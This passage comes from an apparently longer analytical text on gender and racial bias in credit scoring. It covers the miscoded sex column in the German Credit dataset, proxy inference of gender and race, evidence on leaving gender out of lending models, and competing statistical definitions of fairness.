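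To catch combinations of columns that reveal gender, the analyst can train a second model to predict gender from the columns the credit model will use, and test it on records held back from training. Accuracy is a poor measure of the result, because guessing "man" for every German borrower would be right 69 percent of the time. A better measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. It runs from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on the proportions of women and men in the data. Ceccon and colleagues got 0.93 for women in the US income data, and *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) reports up to 0.65 for Taiwanese credit card customers.

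*An Experimental Study* uses another technique, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the columns depend on each other. It treats any path between sex and the outcome as a sign that the data may be biased. This inference is premature, because a path will appear whenever women and men really repay at different rates, and the diagram doesn't show whether the cause is unfair treatment, false labels or a difference in income.

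### Comparing the table with applicants and the population

A count of women means little without something to compare it with. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide from the financial-inclusion organisation CGAP, recommends listing each gender's share of applications, approval rate, share of loans and rate of bad loans. Adding each gender's share of the adult population shows where women drop out. If women are half of adults but a fifth of applicants, the cause is marketing, products or who expects to be refused. If they are half of applicants but a fifth of borrowers, the cause is the lender's decisions.

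Comparing the records with the applicants also shows whether rebalancing the table would correct an error or only reduce accuracy. An analyst with only the German file can't make this comparison, because the file has no rejected applicants.

### The coding error in the German data

The 310 "women" in the German data are a mixture of women and men. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the same data, drawing on older German sources and a report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping. According to its documentation, sex "cannot be recovered" from the column, because single men share a code with women who aren't single. The other codes were wrong too:

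| Code | Loans | Defaults | Meaning in the 1994 dictionary | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | 109 | Divorced, separated or married women | Women who are not single, and single men |
| 3 | 548 | 146 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | 25 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

So the 690 borrowers recorded as men include 92 single women, and the 310 recorded as women include an unknown number of single men. A careful count might have raised suspicion earlier, because the 1994 dictionary has a fifth code, for single women, that no borrower in the file has. A bank would be unlikely to lend to 310 women without at least one of them being single.

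The file doesn't show whether women or men defaulted more. Leaving aside widows, whom the code table doesn't assign a code, it could contain anywhere from 92 to 402 women. If everyone with code 2 who repaid was a woman and everyone with code 2 who defaulted was a single man, women's default rate would be 25 out of 293, or 9 percent, against 39 percent for men. If the reverse were true, women's rate would be 134 out of 201, or 67 percent, against 21 percent for men. Neither extreme is believable, but the data are consistent with a gap in either direction.

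Even with a correct gender column, the default rates would be unrealistic. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and whoever assembled the sample deliberately included a much higher share of bad loans than the bank had. Suppose the bank's true default rate was 5 percent. Raising it to 30 percent multiplies the odds of default by about eight. Undoing that would lower the 35.2 and 27.7 percent of the usual reading to roughly 6.2 and 4.5 percent, shrinking the gap from 7.5 points to less than 2. If the oversampling affected both groups equally, it did not change the ratio between their odds of default, but it inflated the difference in percentage points.

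These errors matter because the dataset is so popular. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 articles on fairness and found that 35 used German Credit, making it the third most common dataset. The survey lists eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as the protected attribute, after Grömping had published the correction. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still splits the column into male and female, as *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) did. Many people never look at the original codes because their software converts them. AIF360, a toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, turns the codes into "male" and "female" in the code for its *german dataset*, and the R package fairml includes a ready-made gender column in its *German Credit Data*.

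Comparisons of algorithms in these papers may still be sound, because code 2 does divide the borrowers into two groups, and an algorithm that equalises approvals between the 310 and the 690 does what it was designed to do. But the results don't show whether women are treated fairly, since an algorithm could close this "gender gap" by approving more single men and fewer single women. The same problem affects explanations of unfairness. Hurlin and colleagues traced the unfairness of one model to six columns, including whether the borrower had a telephone, but nobody can tell whether those columns separate women from men or only code 2 from the rest. Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from this file "noisy at best", which seems too mild for papers that draw conclusions about gender. Studies that use age instead, as Ceccon and colleagues did, avoid this error, but the data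 are still old, few and affected by oversampling.

### Women's share in other credit datasets

Women are the majority in several of the best-known alternatives. *Default of Credit Card Clients* (Yeh, 2009) contains records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan from 2005, with a separate column for gender. Home Credit, a lender to people with little or no credit history, released 307,511 labelled loan applications in 2018 for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. A small loan-approval file, also from Kaggle, is at the other extreme. *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning* (2020) calls it the "Gender Set". The table compares these datasets with the German data and three lenders' private records.

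| Dataset | Records | Women's share | Default rate, women | Default rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, as usually read | 1,000 | 31% (wrong) | 35.2% (wrong) | 27.7% (wrong) |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 60% | 20.8% | 24.2% |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 66% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| "Gender Set" | 597 | 19% | No repayment data | No repayment data |
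| TymeBank, South Africa (private) | 15,138 | 68% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| AB Bank Zambia (private) | Not reported | 57% | 5% | 7% |
| Spanish microlender (private) | 129,457 | 41% | 34.9% | 35.8% |

The default rates can't be compared between rows, because each lender defines default differently and measures it over a different period. Within each row, women default less often than men, except in German Credit, the only file whose gender column is wrong. A researcher who relied on that file would get the opposite impression. All of these figures are also subject to selective labels, because they cover only people who got credit.

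INSEAD Knowledge puts women's share of past borrowers worldwide at about 20 percent, but only the smallest of these files has a similar share. Women make up about two-thirds of Home Credit's records, which the INSEAD researchers used to simulate rebalancing. In a dataset like that, men are the group at risk of getting scores that fit women better. An analyst should therefore count the men and women in a dataset before assuming that women are the minority.

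Published summaries need checking against the files. Hurlin and colleagues found that most models trained on the Taiwan data passed their fairness tests, and suggested that this was because gender had no significant correlation with default. A direct count contradicts that explanation, because the 3.4-point gap between men's and women's default rates has a $z$ of about 6.9, far beyond chance. The association is weak, with a V of only 0.04, and a model can pass a fairness test despite it. For PAKDD, *An Experimental Study* lists a ratio of 2.83 to 1 with bad credit as the first class. Taken literally, this means 74 percent of customers were bad, which no lender could survive, so the ratio is almost certainly reversed and the true figure is about 26 percent. The study doesn't give the share of women, so anyone who wants it has to count the records, preferably before deleting the incomplete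 ones.

The "Gender Set" has fewer women than men, with 113 women and 484 men. But its outcome variable is the lender's decision, which was a refusal for 31 percent of applications, and it has no information about repayment.

### Inferring gender from first names

Many loan tables have no gender or race column at all, often because the law stops lenders from asking. Analysts then estimate the missing attribute from other information. For gender, they usually look up the first name in a reference list, such as a register of births:

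$$P(\text{woman}\mid\text{name})=\frac{\text{women with that name}}{\text{everyone with that name}}$$

Year of birth makes it easier to estimate gender from a name, because some names once given mostly to boys are now given mostly to girls. Unusual spellings, initials and names that differ in gender between countries make the estimate less accurate. *Comparison and Benchmark of Name-to-Gender Inference Services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five services on 7,076 names. The best one got the gender wrong or gave no answer for about 8 percent of them, and the services did worse on Asian names. A single error rate can therefore hide much higher error rates for immigrants and ethnic minorities. Names also can't show that someone's gender is neither male nor female.

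Random labeling errors make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, especially if one group is small. Suppose a table has 200 women, of whom 20 percent default, and 800 men, of whom 30 percent default. If the name list mislabels 10 percent of each group, the people it labels as women are 180 women and 80 men, with a default rate of about 23 percent. The people it labels as men are nearly all men, and their default rate is just under 30 percent. The true gap of 10 points therefore appears as less than 7. With equal numbers of women and men, the same error rate would leave a gap of 8 points.

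This calculation assumes that classification errors are unrelated to repayment. If the people with misclassified names are mostly recent immigrants who repay unusually well, the errors can move the gap in either direction.

### Inferring race from surname and address

The standard method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009 for research on health care. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the US census who has the applicant's surname, and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

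$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, area})=\frac{P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid\text{race})}{\sum_{k}P(k\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid k)}$$

The sum in the denominator is over all racial groups $k$. The second factor in the numerator is the share of the country's members of that race who live in the applicant's area. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 5 in 10,000 of its Black people. The relative weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2/2.6, or 77 percent. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

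The simplest way to use such probabilities is to pick a threshold, say 80 percent, and assign a race to everyone above it. The applicant with 77 percent would then drop out of the analysis, as would many others, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study commissioned by a lenders' trade association, found that an 80 percent threshold correctly identified less than a quarter of Black borrowers in mortgage data. The sponsor had an interest in discrediting the method, but the result is unsurprising for such a strict threshold. The Black borrowers it does identify also tend to live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, so they may differ in income and credit history from Black borrowers elsewhere.

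The alternative is to use the probabilities as weights. The applicant in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one, and the estimated approval rate for a group is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that applicant $i$ belongs to the group and $y_i$ is 1 if the lender approved that person and 0 otherwise. Nobody drops out. But weighting has a bias of its own, and it is easiest to see with numbers.

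For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two areas. Each applicant has an 80 percent probability of being Black in the first area and a 20 percent probability in the second. These probabilities are accurate, and everyone else is white. The lender approves 60 percent of applicants in the first area and 80 percent in the second, treating Black and white applicants alike within each area. The true approval rates are therefore 64 percent for Black applicants and 76 percent for white applicants, a gap of 12 points. Weighting applicants by these probabilities gives exactly this gap, but a threshold gives a gap of 20 points because it labels everyone in the first area Black and everyone in the second white.

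Suppose the overall approval rates in the two areas stay the same, but within each area the lender approves Black applicants 10 points less often than white ones. The true gap rises to 18.4 points. The threshold still gives 20, and weighting still gives 12 because the probabilities depend only on name and address and the area totals haven't changed.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out the general rule in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. The weighted estimate for a group is off by

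$$-\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,Y\mid Z)\big]}{P(A=1)}$$

where $A$ is 1 for members of the group, $Y$ is 1 for approval and $Z$ is the name and address. The numerator averages how far membership and approval go together among people with the same name and address. It is zero in the first version of the example. In the second it is −0.016, and dividing by 0.5 and reversing the sign gives an error of 3.2 points, which is why the estimated rate for Black applicants stays at 64 percent when the true rate is 60.8. In mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that thresholds generally exaggerated racial gaps, by an amount that varied a lot with the threshold, while weighting tended to understate them.

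Weighting is therefore least reliable for detecting disparate treatment by race among people with the same name and address, so a small weighted gap doesn't rule out discrimination by the lender. If an analyst can get the true attribute for even a few thousand customers, for example from a voluntary survey or mortgage files, they can measure the error directly by comparing the estimates with the true values, as long as those customers resemble the rest.

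## What happens when gender is left out of the model

Lenders accused of bias often say that their model never receives the applicant's gender, as Goldman Sachs did over the Apple Card. Researchers call this policy "fairness through unawareness", and the law requires it in the US and many other countries. Critics raise two objections to it. The first is that other columns act as proxies for gender, so the model can still infer it. The second is that the model loses information it needs to judge risk accurately. If women and men with the same details repay at different rates, a model without gender can't tell them apart and will misjudge women's risk.

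### The argument for unawareness

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lender treats women unfairly only if an applicant's gender affects the decision.
2. If the model never receives gender, gender can't affect the decision.
3. So a lender whose model never receives gender doesn't treat women unfairly.

The second premise is true in the narrow sense that a model using only the recorded details $x$ gives a woman and a man with the same $x$ the same score. Anyone with the list of columns can check that the lender is following the rule against using gender, and the rule stops a lender from deliberately lowering women's scores.

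Leaving gender out protects applicants most where people would otherwise make the decisions. Jung, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, found that loan officers were biased by gender, mainly because they were generous to men rather than harsh to women. A model that isn't given applicants' names can't favor men in this way.

But gender can also affect a decision indirectly. Being a woman may influence a person's occupation or the length of her credit history, and those details influence the score. The proxy objection is that the second premise is false in this broader sense of "affect". The missing-information objection is that the first premise is false, because ignoring gender can itself be unfair if the same details mean different things for women and men.

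The objection about proxies calls for deleting more columns, while the objection about missing information calls for putting gender back. The more the other columns reveal about gender, the more they can serve as proxies, but the less information is lost by leaving gender out, provided the model makes full use of them. In real tables they reveal gender only partly, so both problems can occur. INSEAD's *Removing Demographic Data Can Make AI Discrimination Worse* (2023), a summary of research by Kelley and colleagues, mentions both incomplete inferences and partial substitution by proxies.

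### How other columns stand in for gender

Suppose the correct score is $bx + cg$ plus a constant, where $x$ is 1 for people in a certain occupation and $g$ is 1 for women. If the software can use only $x$, a linear regression gives the occupation a weight of

$$\tilde b = b + c\,a$$

where $a$ is women's share of the people in that occupation minus their share of everyone else. The same is roughly true of logistic regression.

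For example, say women repay 5 percentage points more often than men in the same occupation, and the occupation itself makes no difference ($c=5$, $b=0$). If women are 80 percent of the people in this occupation and 30 percent of the rest, then $a=0.5$ and the model predicts a repayment rate 2.5 points higher for everyone in the occupation than for everyone else. It overestimates how often the men in this occupation repay and underestimates how often women in other occupations do. If women repaid 5 points less often than men, the same column would lower the prediction for people in this occupation by 2.5 points. A column that is a strong proxy for gender can therefore help or hurt women, depending on the sign of $c$.

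*The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) describes a case of this from motor insurance. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers use gender to set prices. The industry expected women's premiums to rise, since women are safer drivers. But women's and men's premiums still differed, because insurers could still use columns such as occupation. These proxies seem to have preserved part of women's discount.

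### Predicting gender from Taiwanese credit records

In January 2026, Navya and colleagues tested for proxies for gender in the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. They trained twelve versions of a model that predicts default, all without gender, some with personal details such as age and marital status and some with financial columns only. Then they trained a second set of models to predict each customer's gender from the same columns. The best of these gender models had an AUC of 0.65.

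Suppose a model estimates each person's probability of being a woman, giving 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for three women and 0.7 and 0.3 for two men. The woman has the higher probability in four of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

An AUC of 0.65 is well above chance, but it isn't much use for guessing an individual customer's gender. If the model's scores for women and for men follow bell curves of the same width, the best possible guesses would be right about 64 percent of the time. Guessing "woman" every time would be right 60 percent of the time, because 60 percent of the customers are women.

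Age contributed most to the predictions, followed by marital status. Among the financial columns, the credit limit and the latest bill contributed most. The credit limit is a particular concern because it reflects a lender's earlier decision. If that lender gave women lower limits than their finances justified, a new model that treats a low limit as a warning sign will perpetuate that treatment. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) provides some evidence of such treatment at a different lender, Home Credit. It estimates that women in Home Credit's records would have received larger loans if the lender had treated them like comparable men, and that differences in repayment don't justify the gap.

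Navya and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that their default models contain hidden discrimination. The columns contain enough information to predict gender, but this doesn't show that the default models use that information or that any use of it harms women. All twelve default models passed the usual fairness measures, with nearly equal approval rates for women and men and negligible differences in error rates. Women in this dataset also default less often than men, by 3.4 percentage points. If that holds among customers with the same details, the formula implies that column values typical of women will tend to raise scores.

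The study also found that some columns, especially age, affected predictions for women and men differently. This can happen even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. If the women in a table are younger on average, age will move their scores in a different direction from men's.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the models were fair either. Their accuracy was 76 to 78 percent, and approving everyone would have been right about 78 percent of the time, so they may not show how a lender's best model would behave. A perfectly accurate model would also approve women at a rate about 3 percentage points higher than men. Equal approval rates could therefore mean that the models lacked the information to fully account for women's better repayment.

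### Adding supermarket data

Lenders are increasingly interested in data from outside finance, such as shopping and phone records, partly because these can help people with little credit history. Such data can also contain many proxies for sensitive attributes such as gender. *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions* (Lee and Yang, 2024) examines 30,005 people who held both a credit card and a supermarket loyalty card from the same conglomerate, operating in Asia and Africa. Only 14 percent were women. The card issuer didn't use gender in its decisions, but the conglomerate's membership scheme recorded it, so the researchers could train a model without gender and then check its accuracy for each group.

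Accuracy was measured with an AUC for default, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer of the same gender. With ordinary credit data alone, the AUC was 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women. The model was then retrained 410 times, each time with spending on one product category added. About half of the categories narrowed the gap, a quarter widened it, and the rest made no significant difference. Frozen nuggets and breaded meats widened the gap most, while bar soap reversed it, making the model more accurate for women than for men.

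The gap widened or narrowed depending on whether spending on the proxy product was more closely related to default among women or among men. Stronger proxies made the change larger but didn't determine its direction. Spending on feminine hygiene products and spending on canned meat were about equally good at revealing gender, but hygiene products widened the gap and canned meat narrowed it.

This fits the pooled-rate formula. If heavy spending on some product is a warning sign only in women, a model with no information about gender averages the warning over everyone who buys the product, while a model with strong proxies for gender can apply it to women only. Deleting every proxy would prevent the model from singling out women in this way.

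The result is uncertain because only about 400 of the women defaulted, so the sampling error of the women's AUC is around 0.015, as large as the original gap. Comparisons between products are more reliable because they involve the same people. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because the model can become less accurate for men. Only 56 percent of the categories improved accuracy overall.

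The study also measures how accurate the predictions are, not how many women would get credit. Women in this portfolio defaulted more often than men (9.7 versus 8.0 percent), so a model that predicted women's defaults better might well approve fewer women.

### Car loans with and without gender

One way to test the missing-information objection directly is to train the same model with and without gender and compare who gets the loans. Andreeva and Matuszyk did this with 79,386 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women had 27 percent of the loans and defaulted less often than men (1.30 percent against 1.82 percent). A default meant two missed monthly payments in a row.

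Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted a logistic regression to predict default from gender and eleven other details, including the price of the car and the applicant's occupation. Gender had a weight of −0.457 in the log-odds of default, so a woman's odds of default were 37 percent lower than those of a man with the same other details. When they refitted the model without gender, its AUC on loans held back for testing barely changed, going from 0.8901 to 0.8898.

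The decisions did change. The researchers compared unmarried women with unmarried men, because in married couples it is usually the husband who applies. If the lender rejects 60 percent of unmarried applicants, the rejection rates are:

| Model | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With gender | 45% | 71% |
| Without gender | 54% | 65% |

So many decisions can change without changing the AUC because the AUC compares people who default with people who repay, and more than 98 percent of these borrowers repaid. If a woman who would repay drops from just above the cut-off to just below it, and a man who would repay takes her place, the AUC stays about the same. A lender that monitors only its model's accuracy won't notice that leaving out gender has changed who gets loans.

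In the same data, when gender was removed, the model gave more weight to columns correlated with being a woman, which served as proxies. People in mostly female occupations had odds of default 40 percent lower than people in neutral occupations when the model included gender, and 46 percent lower when it did not. Being widowed rather than married multiplied the odds of default by 3.2 with gender in the model and by 2.8 without it. Both changes are in the direction the formula predicts, and they restored only part of the advantage women had lost.

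A regulator worried about proxies might also want to ban marital status, income and occupation, the columns most directly linked to gender. Removing these as well lowered the AUC from 0.8898 to 0.8813, a small but statistically significant loss. It would presumably also take away the bonus that women were getting through those columns.

A model with a gender column can still misestimate women's risk, because the column moves every woman's score by the same amount. Andreeva and Matuszyk therefore trained separate models for women and men, and found that some characteristics predicted default quite differently. Compared with being married, being single multiplied the odds of default by 5.4 for men and 2.3 for women. The combined model without gender used 4.3 for both, so its estimate for single women largely reflected the record of single men. The error can also favour women. Having three or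 more children tripled a woman's odds of default and had no clear effect for men, but the combined model multiplied the odds by only 1.4 for both. These estimates are rough because only 220 women in the training data defaulted.

The rejection rates come from a simulation on people who had all been given loans, and almost all of them repaid, so no bank would reject 60 percent of them. The rates show the direction of gender's effect on decisions, but not how many women this bank rejected because it couldn't use gender.

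There is similar evidence from a Mexican credit card for people without a credit history. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, compared one model for everybody with separate models for women and men. The separate models approved 12.3 percent of the women whom the combined model rejected, and rejected 4.0 percent of the women whom it approved. There were 2.6 times as many newly approved women as newly rejected ones, so women's approval rate rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Men's approvals and the default rate hardly changed. The abstract of the revised paper, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), no longer mentions the gender result, so it may not be as firm as the first version suggested. In the US, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a fintech platform whose model excludes gender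 and found that the model overestimated women's risk.

### Three legal regimes simulated on Home Credit data

The most cited evidence against unawareness is a simulation by Kelley and colleagues, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, which uses public records of more than 300,000 Home Credit borrowers to imitate lenders under three kinds of law. In the first, as in Singapore, a lender may collect gender and use it in its model. In the second, as in the European Union, it may collect gender but not use it in decisions about individuals. In the third, as in the US, it may do neither.

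The main result, reported in an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, is that banning gender data raised discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25 percent. In another simulation, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting lenders use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged.

The "2.8 times" depends on how the researchers measured discrimination. They used the positive predictive value, which is the share of a group's approved applicants who repay:

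$$\text{PPV}_g = P(Y=1 \mid \text{approved},\ G=g)$$

If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender seems to have held women to a higher standard. In the earlier employment example, the lender without gender data approves only people with five years' employment. The approved women repay 96 percent of the time and the approved men 90 percent, a gap of 6 points. If the lender can use gender, it also approves the women with three years' employment, who repay 92 percent of the time. The repayment rate for approved women then falls to 94 percent, and the gap narrows to 4 points.

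A gap of 4 points remains even though every score is now correct and the cut-off is the same for everyone. So a difference in positive predictive value isn't proof of unfair treatment, and other measures could give a very different figure from 2.8. A ratio also doesn't show how large the gaps are. If the gap was 0.1 percentage points with gender in the model, a gap 2.8 times as large would still be only 0.28 points.

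#### Rebalancing and inferring gender

Kelley and colleagues also tested three options for a lender that can't use gender in its decisions. The lender can rebalance the training data by removing men's records (down-sampling) or adding women's (up-sampling). It can use gender only to choose the model's settings, such as how many columns to include, and then fit the weights without it. Or it can train a second model to predict gender in a country where it may collect that data, and use the predictions in place of actual gender elsewhere.

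de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021), in *Why Talking About Ethics Is Not Enough*, quote results from an early version of the research:

| Method | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up-sampling | −2.6% | +0.04% |
| Down-sampling | −9.4% | −0.06% |
| Choosing settings with gender data | −24.6% | −0.11% |
| Using predicted gender | −62.1% | +0.01% |

The final figures differ somewhat from the early results. INSEAD Knowledge reports that using predicted gender removed almost 70 percent of the discrimination and raised profit by 0.15 percent. But the early results suggest that rebalancing the data does much less than supplying the missing gender information. This is to be expected, because a model trained on balanced data still has to give the same score to a woman and a man whose other details are the same.

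#### Were women the minority?

The researchers say they got this result because women were a minority of borrowers, so the model learned mainly from men. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, the lead researcher calls women "the minority population." But about two-thirds of the borrowers in Home Credit's public file are women, so this explanation can't be right unless the researchers changed the mix before training.

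The missing-information objection applies even when women are not a minority. If the other columns contain no information about gender, a model without it gives everyone the average risk, which is too high for women whenever they default less often than men. In Home Credit's records, 7.0 percent of women and 10.1 percent of men default, a difference of 3.1 points. Women make up 66 percent of the records, so the average overstates their risk by 0.34 × 3.1, or about 1 point. The overstatement grows as women's share shrinks, and would be 2.5 points if they made up 20 percent.

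#### Why the model did not find gender by itself

Kelley and colleagues could infer gender from the other columns with up to 91 percent accuracy. Guessing "woman" every time would be 66 percent accurate in the public file, so gender is far easier to predict from Home Credit's columns than from the Taiwanese ones. The credit model without gender still misjudged women, even though the other columns contained nearly all the information it needed.

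The likely reason is that the two models learn from different labels. A model trained to predict gender is given each person's gender during training and can combine hundreds of weak clues to it. A model trained to predict default gains little from those clues, because gender helps only slightly to predict default. The software will often drop columns that each improve the prediction only slightly. De Oliveira and Ruiz also blame the training process. They report that removing gender changed which columns the software selected and which new ones the analysts could build. They also found that columns built from gender were on average 19 times more important for predicting women's risk than men's.

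This weakens the inference that Navya and colleagues draw from the Taiwanese data. If a credit model can fail to use gender information that is 91 percent accurate, then finding weaker information in a table is little evidence of what the model does with it. An analyst has to examine the model's decisions to find that out.

### The case for keeping gender out

Evidence that women can lose when a model leaves out gender doesn't settle whether lenders should use it. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, told MIT Technology Review that allowing it would let bad actors use race and gender to discriminate "in a way that's very hard to police". A ban is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to check whether gender is in the model. If lenders may use gender when it improves accuracy, the regulator has to judge whether each lender is using it honestly, and a lender can choose data that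 makes gender look useful.

Sean Higgins, who worked on the Mexican study and an earlier one in the Dominican Republic, replies that banks without the data can't check their own models, so people discover problems only when customers complain on Twitter. This is a good argument for collecting gender, but a weaker one for using it in decisions. The lender could hold the data separately and use it only for testing, which would answer much of Selbst's worry. But women would still lose loans to missing information unless the lender then changed the model.

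Selbst also worries about nonbinary and trans people. Loan tables usually have two genders, so a nonbinary applicant has no correct value. In the car loan model, changing the entry from female to male raises a person's predicted odds of default by 58 percent, even if their finances are the same. If the lender infers gender with 91 percent accuracy, it scores 9 in every 100 people as the wrong gender, and some of the women it takes for men will lose loans they should have had.

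Including gender also puts some men at a disadvantage. When Andreeva and Matuszyk added it to the car loan model, the rejection rate for unmarried men rose from 65 to 71 percent. The extra men were refused because other men had defaulted, and since more than 98 percent of the men in the data repaid, most of them would have repaid too. Defenders of unawareness can fairly say that the rule is meant to prevent exactly this. Opponents answer that a model without gender puts safe women at a disadvantage because riskier men defaulted. Any score is based on the records of people who resemble the applicant, and the dispute is over whether gender should count as a resemblance.

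Including gender helps women in these studies because they repaid better than men in the portfolios concerned. Among the supermarket's cardholders, women defaulted more often than men, so including gender could easily have lowered their scores. Similarly, if the records show lower repayment among young borrowers or an ethnic minority, a model that uses age or race will tend to give them lower scores than one that doesn't, even where past discrimination caused the lower repayment.

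## Definitions of fairness and the statistical tests for them

Adding gender to a model can raise women's approval rate and lower men's without changing the model's accuracy. To judge whether the new decisions are fairer, an analyst has to choose what to compare. Machine learning researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, according to Hurlin and colleagues, and don't agree on which is best. The definitions that matter most in lending compare groups by who gets approved, who repays, or both.

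One invented set of decisions is enough to show how they differ. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a loan. Of the men, 640 would repay (80 percent), and of the women, 180 would (90 percent). In each group, the model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 512 | 144 |
| Approved, would default | 48 | 6 |
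| Refused, would repay | 128 | 36 |
| Refused, would default | 112 | 14 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

In the formulas below, $\hat Y=1$ means the lender approves the applicant, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $S$ is the applicant's gender, $w$ or $m$.

### Statistical parity

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=w)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=m)$$

The lender in the example approves 150 of the 200 women (75 percent) and 560 of the 800 men (70 percent), so it violates statistical parity, to the disadvantage of men.

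The definition doesn't involve repayment, so false labels in the repayment records can't distort it, and it doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants would have done. It also suits people who think that the groups don't really differ in the qualities that make a good borrower. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) points out that, on that view, any difference in outcomes is discriminatory.

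A lender can satisfy statistical parity by making worse decisions. To approve 71 percent of each group, this lender would have to approve 8 of the men it refused and refuse 8 of the women it approved. If it picked them at random, about 8 women who would have repaid would lose their loans, and about 4 of the 8 extra men would default. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, object that a default can hurt a borrower more than a refusal does. If the disadvantaged group has the lower repayment rate, equal approval rates may leave more of its members in debt.

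### Conditional statistical parity

Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in certain respects, $X_c$, such as income and credit history:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid X_c=x,\,S=w)=P(\hat Y=1\mid X_c=x,\,S=m)$$

Suppose that 480 of the 800 men and 140 of the 200 women have long credit histories, and that the lender approves 90 percent of people with long histories and 40 percent of people with short ones, whatever their gender. The lender then approves 432 + 128 = 560 men and 126 + 24 = 150 women, the same totals as before. The 5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in credit histories, which are long for 70 percent of women and 60 percent of men, and the decisions satisfy conditional statistical parity given the length of credit history.

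The New York regulator made this kind of comparison when it investigated the Apple Card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used a similar measure, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the extra chance of refusal that comes with belonging to a group when all other factors are held constant.

The result of a test for conditional statistical parity depends heavily on which columns $X_c$ contains. If it contains every column the model uses, any model without gender passes automatically, and conditional statistical parity is equivalent to fairness through unawareness. If it contains only a few, the analyst has to justify the choice. For example, conditioning on an existing credit limit would hide any unfairness in how an earlier lender set it. Hurlin and colleagues suggest using a clustering algorithm to sort applicants into similar groups. The analyst then no longer chooses the columns,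 but this doesn't make the columns any fairer.

The definition can also disadvantage the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues point this out for motor insurance, where women are the safer drivers.

### Equal odds and equal opportunity

Equal odds compares people who would do the same thing with a loan:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,S=w)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,S=m)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

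The example satisfies it because the approval rate is 80 percent for everyone who would repay and 30 percent for everyone who would default. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only at $y=1$.

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equal odds for lending because it allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do, and because it accounts for both kinds of mistake. A lender can refuse a creditworthy person, who loses an opportunity, or lend to a person who can't repay, who ends up in debt. Kumar and colleagues add that equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among qualified applicants only, is close to how US courts have tended to look at lending cases.

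Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among borrowers who would repay, while equal odds also requires them among borrowers who would default. A lender could satisfy equal opportunity by approving 80 percent of good borrowers in both groups, yet still give loans to 18 of the 20 women who couldn't repay them and to a far smaller share of the men who couldn't.

Unlike statistical parity, both definitions depend on repayment labels, which may be wrong and don't exist for refused applicants. A real lender would never find out that 36 of the refused women in the table would have repaid.

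A more basic objection is that correct scores and one cut-off for everybody can still violate equal opportunity, as in the earlier example of missed payments. To meet that standard without better information, the lender would have to approve some people in one group who are riskier than people it refuses in the other.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate:

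$$P(Y=1\mid \text{score}=s,\,S=w)=P(Y=1\mid \text{score}=s,\,S=m)$$

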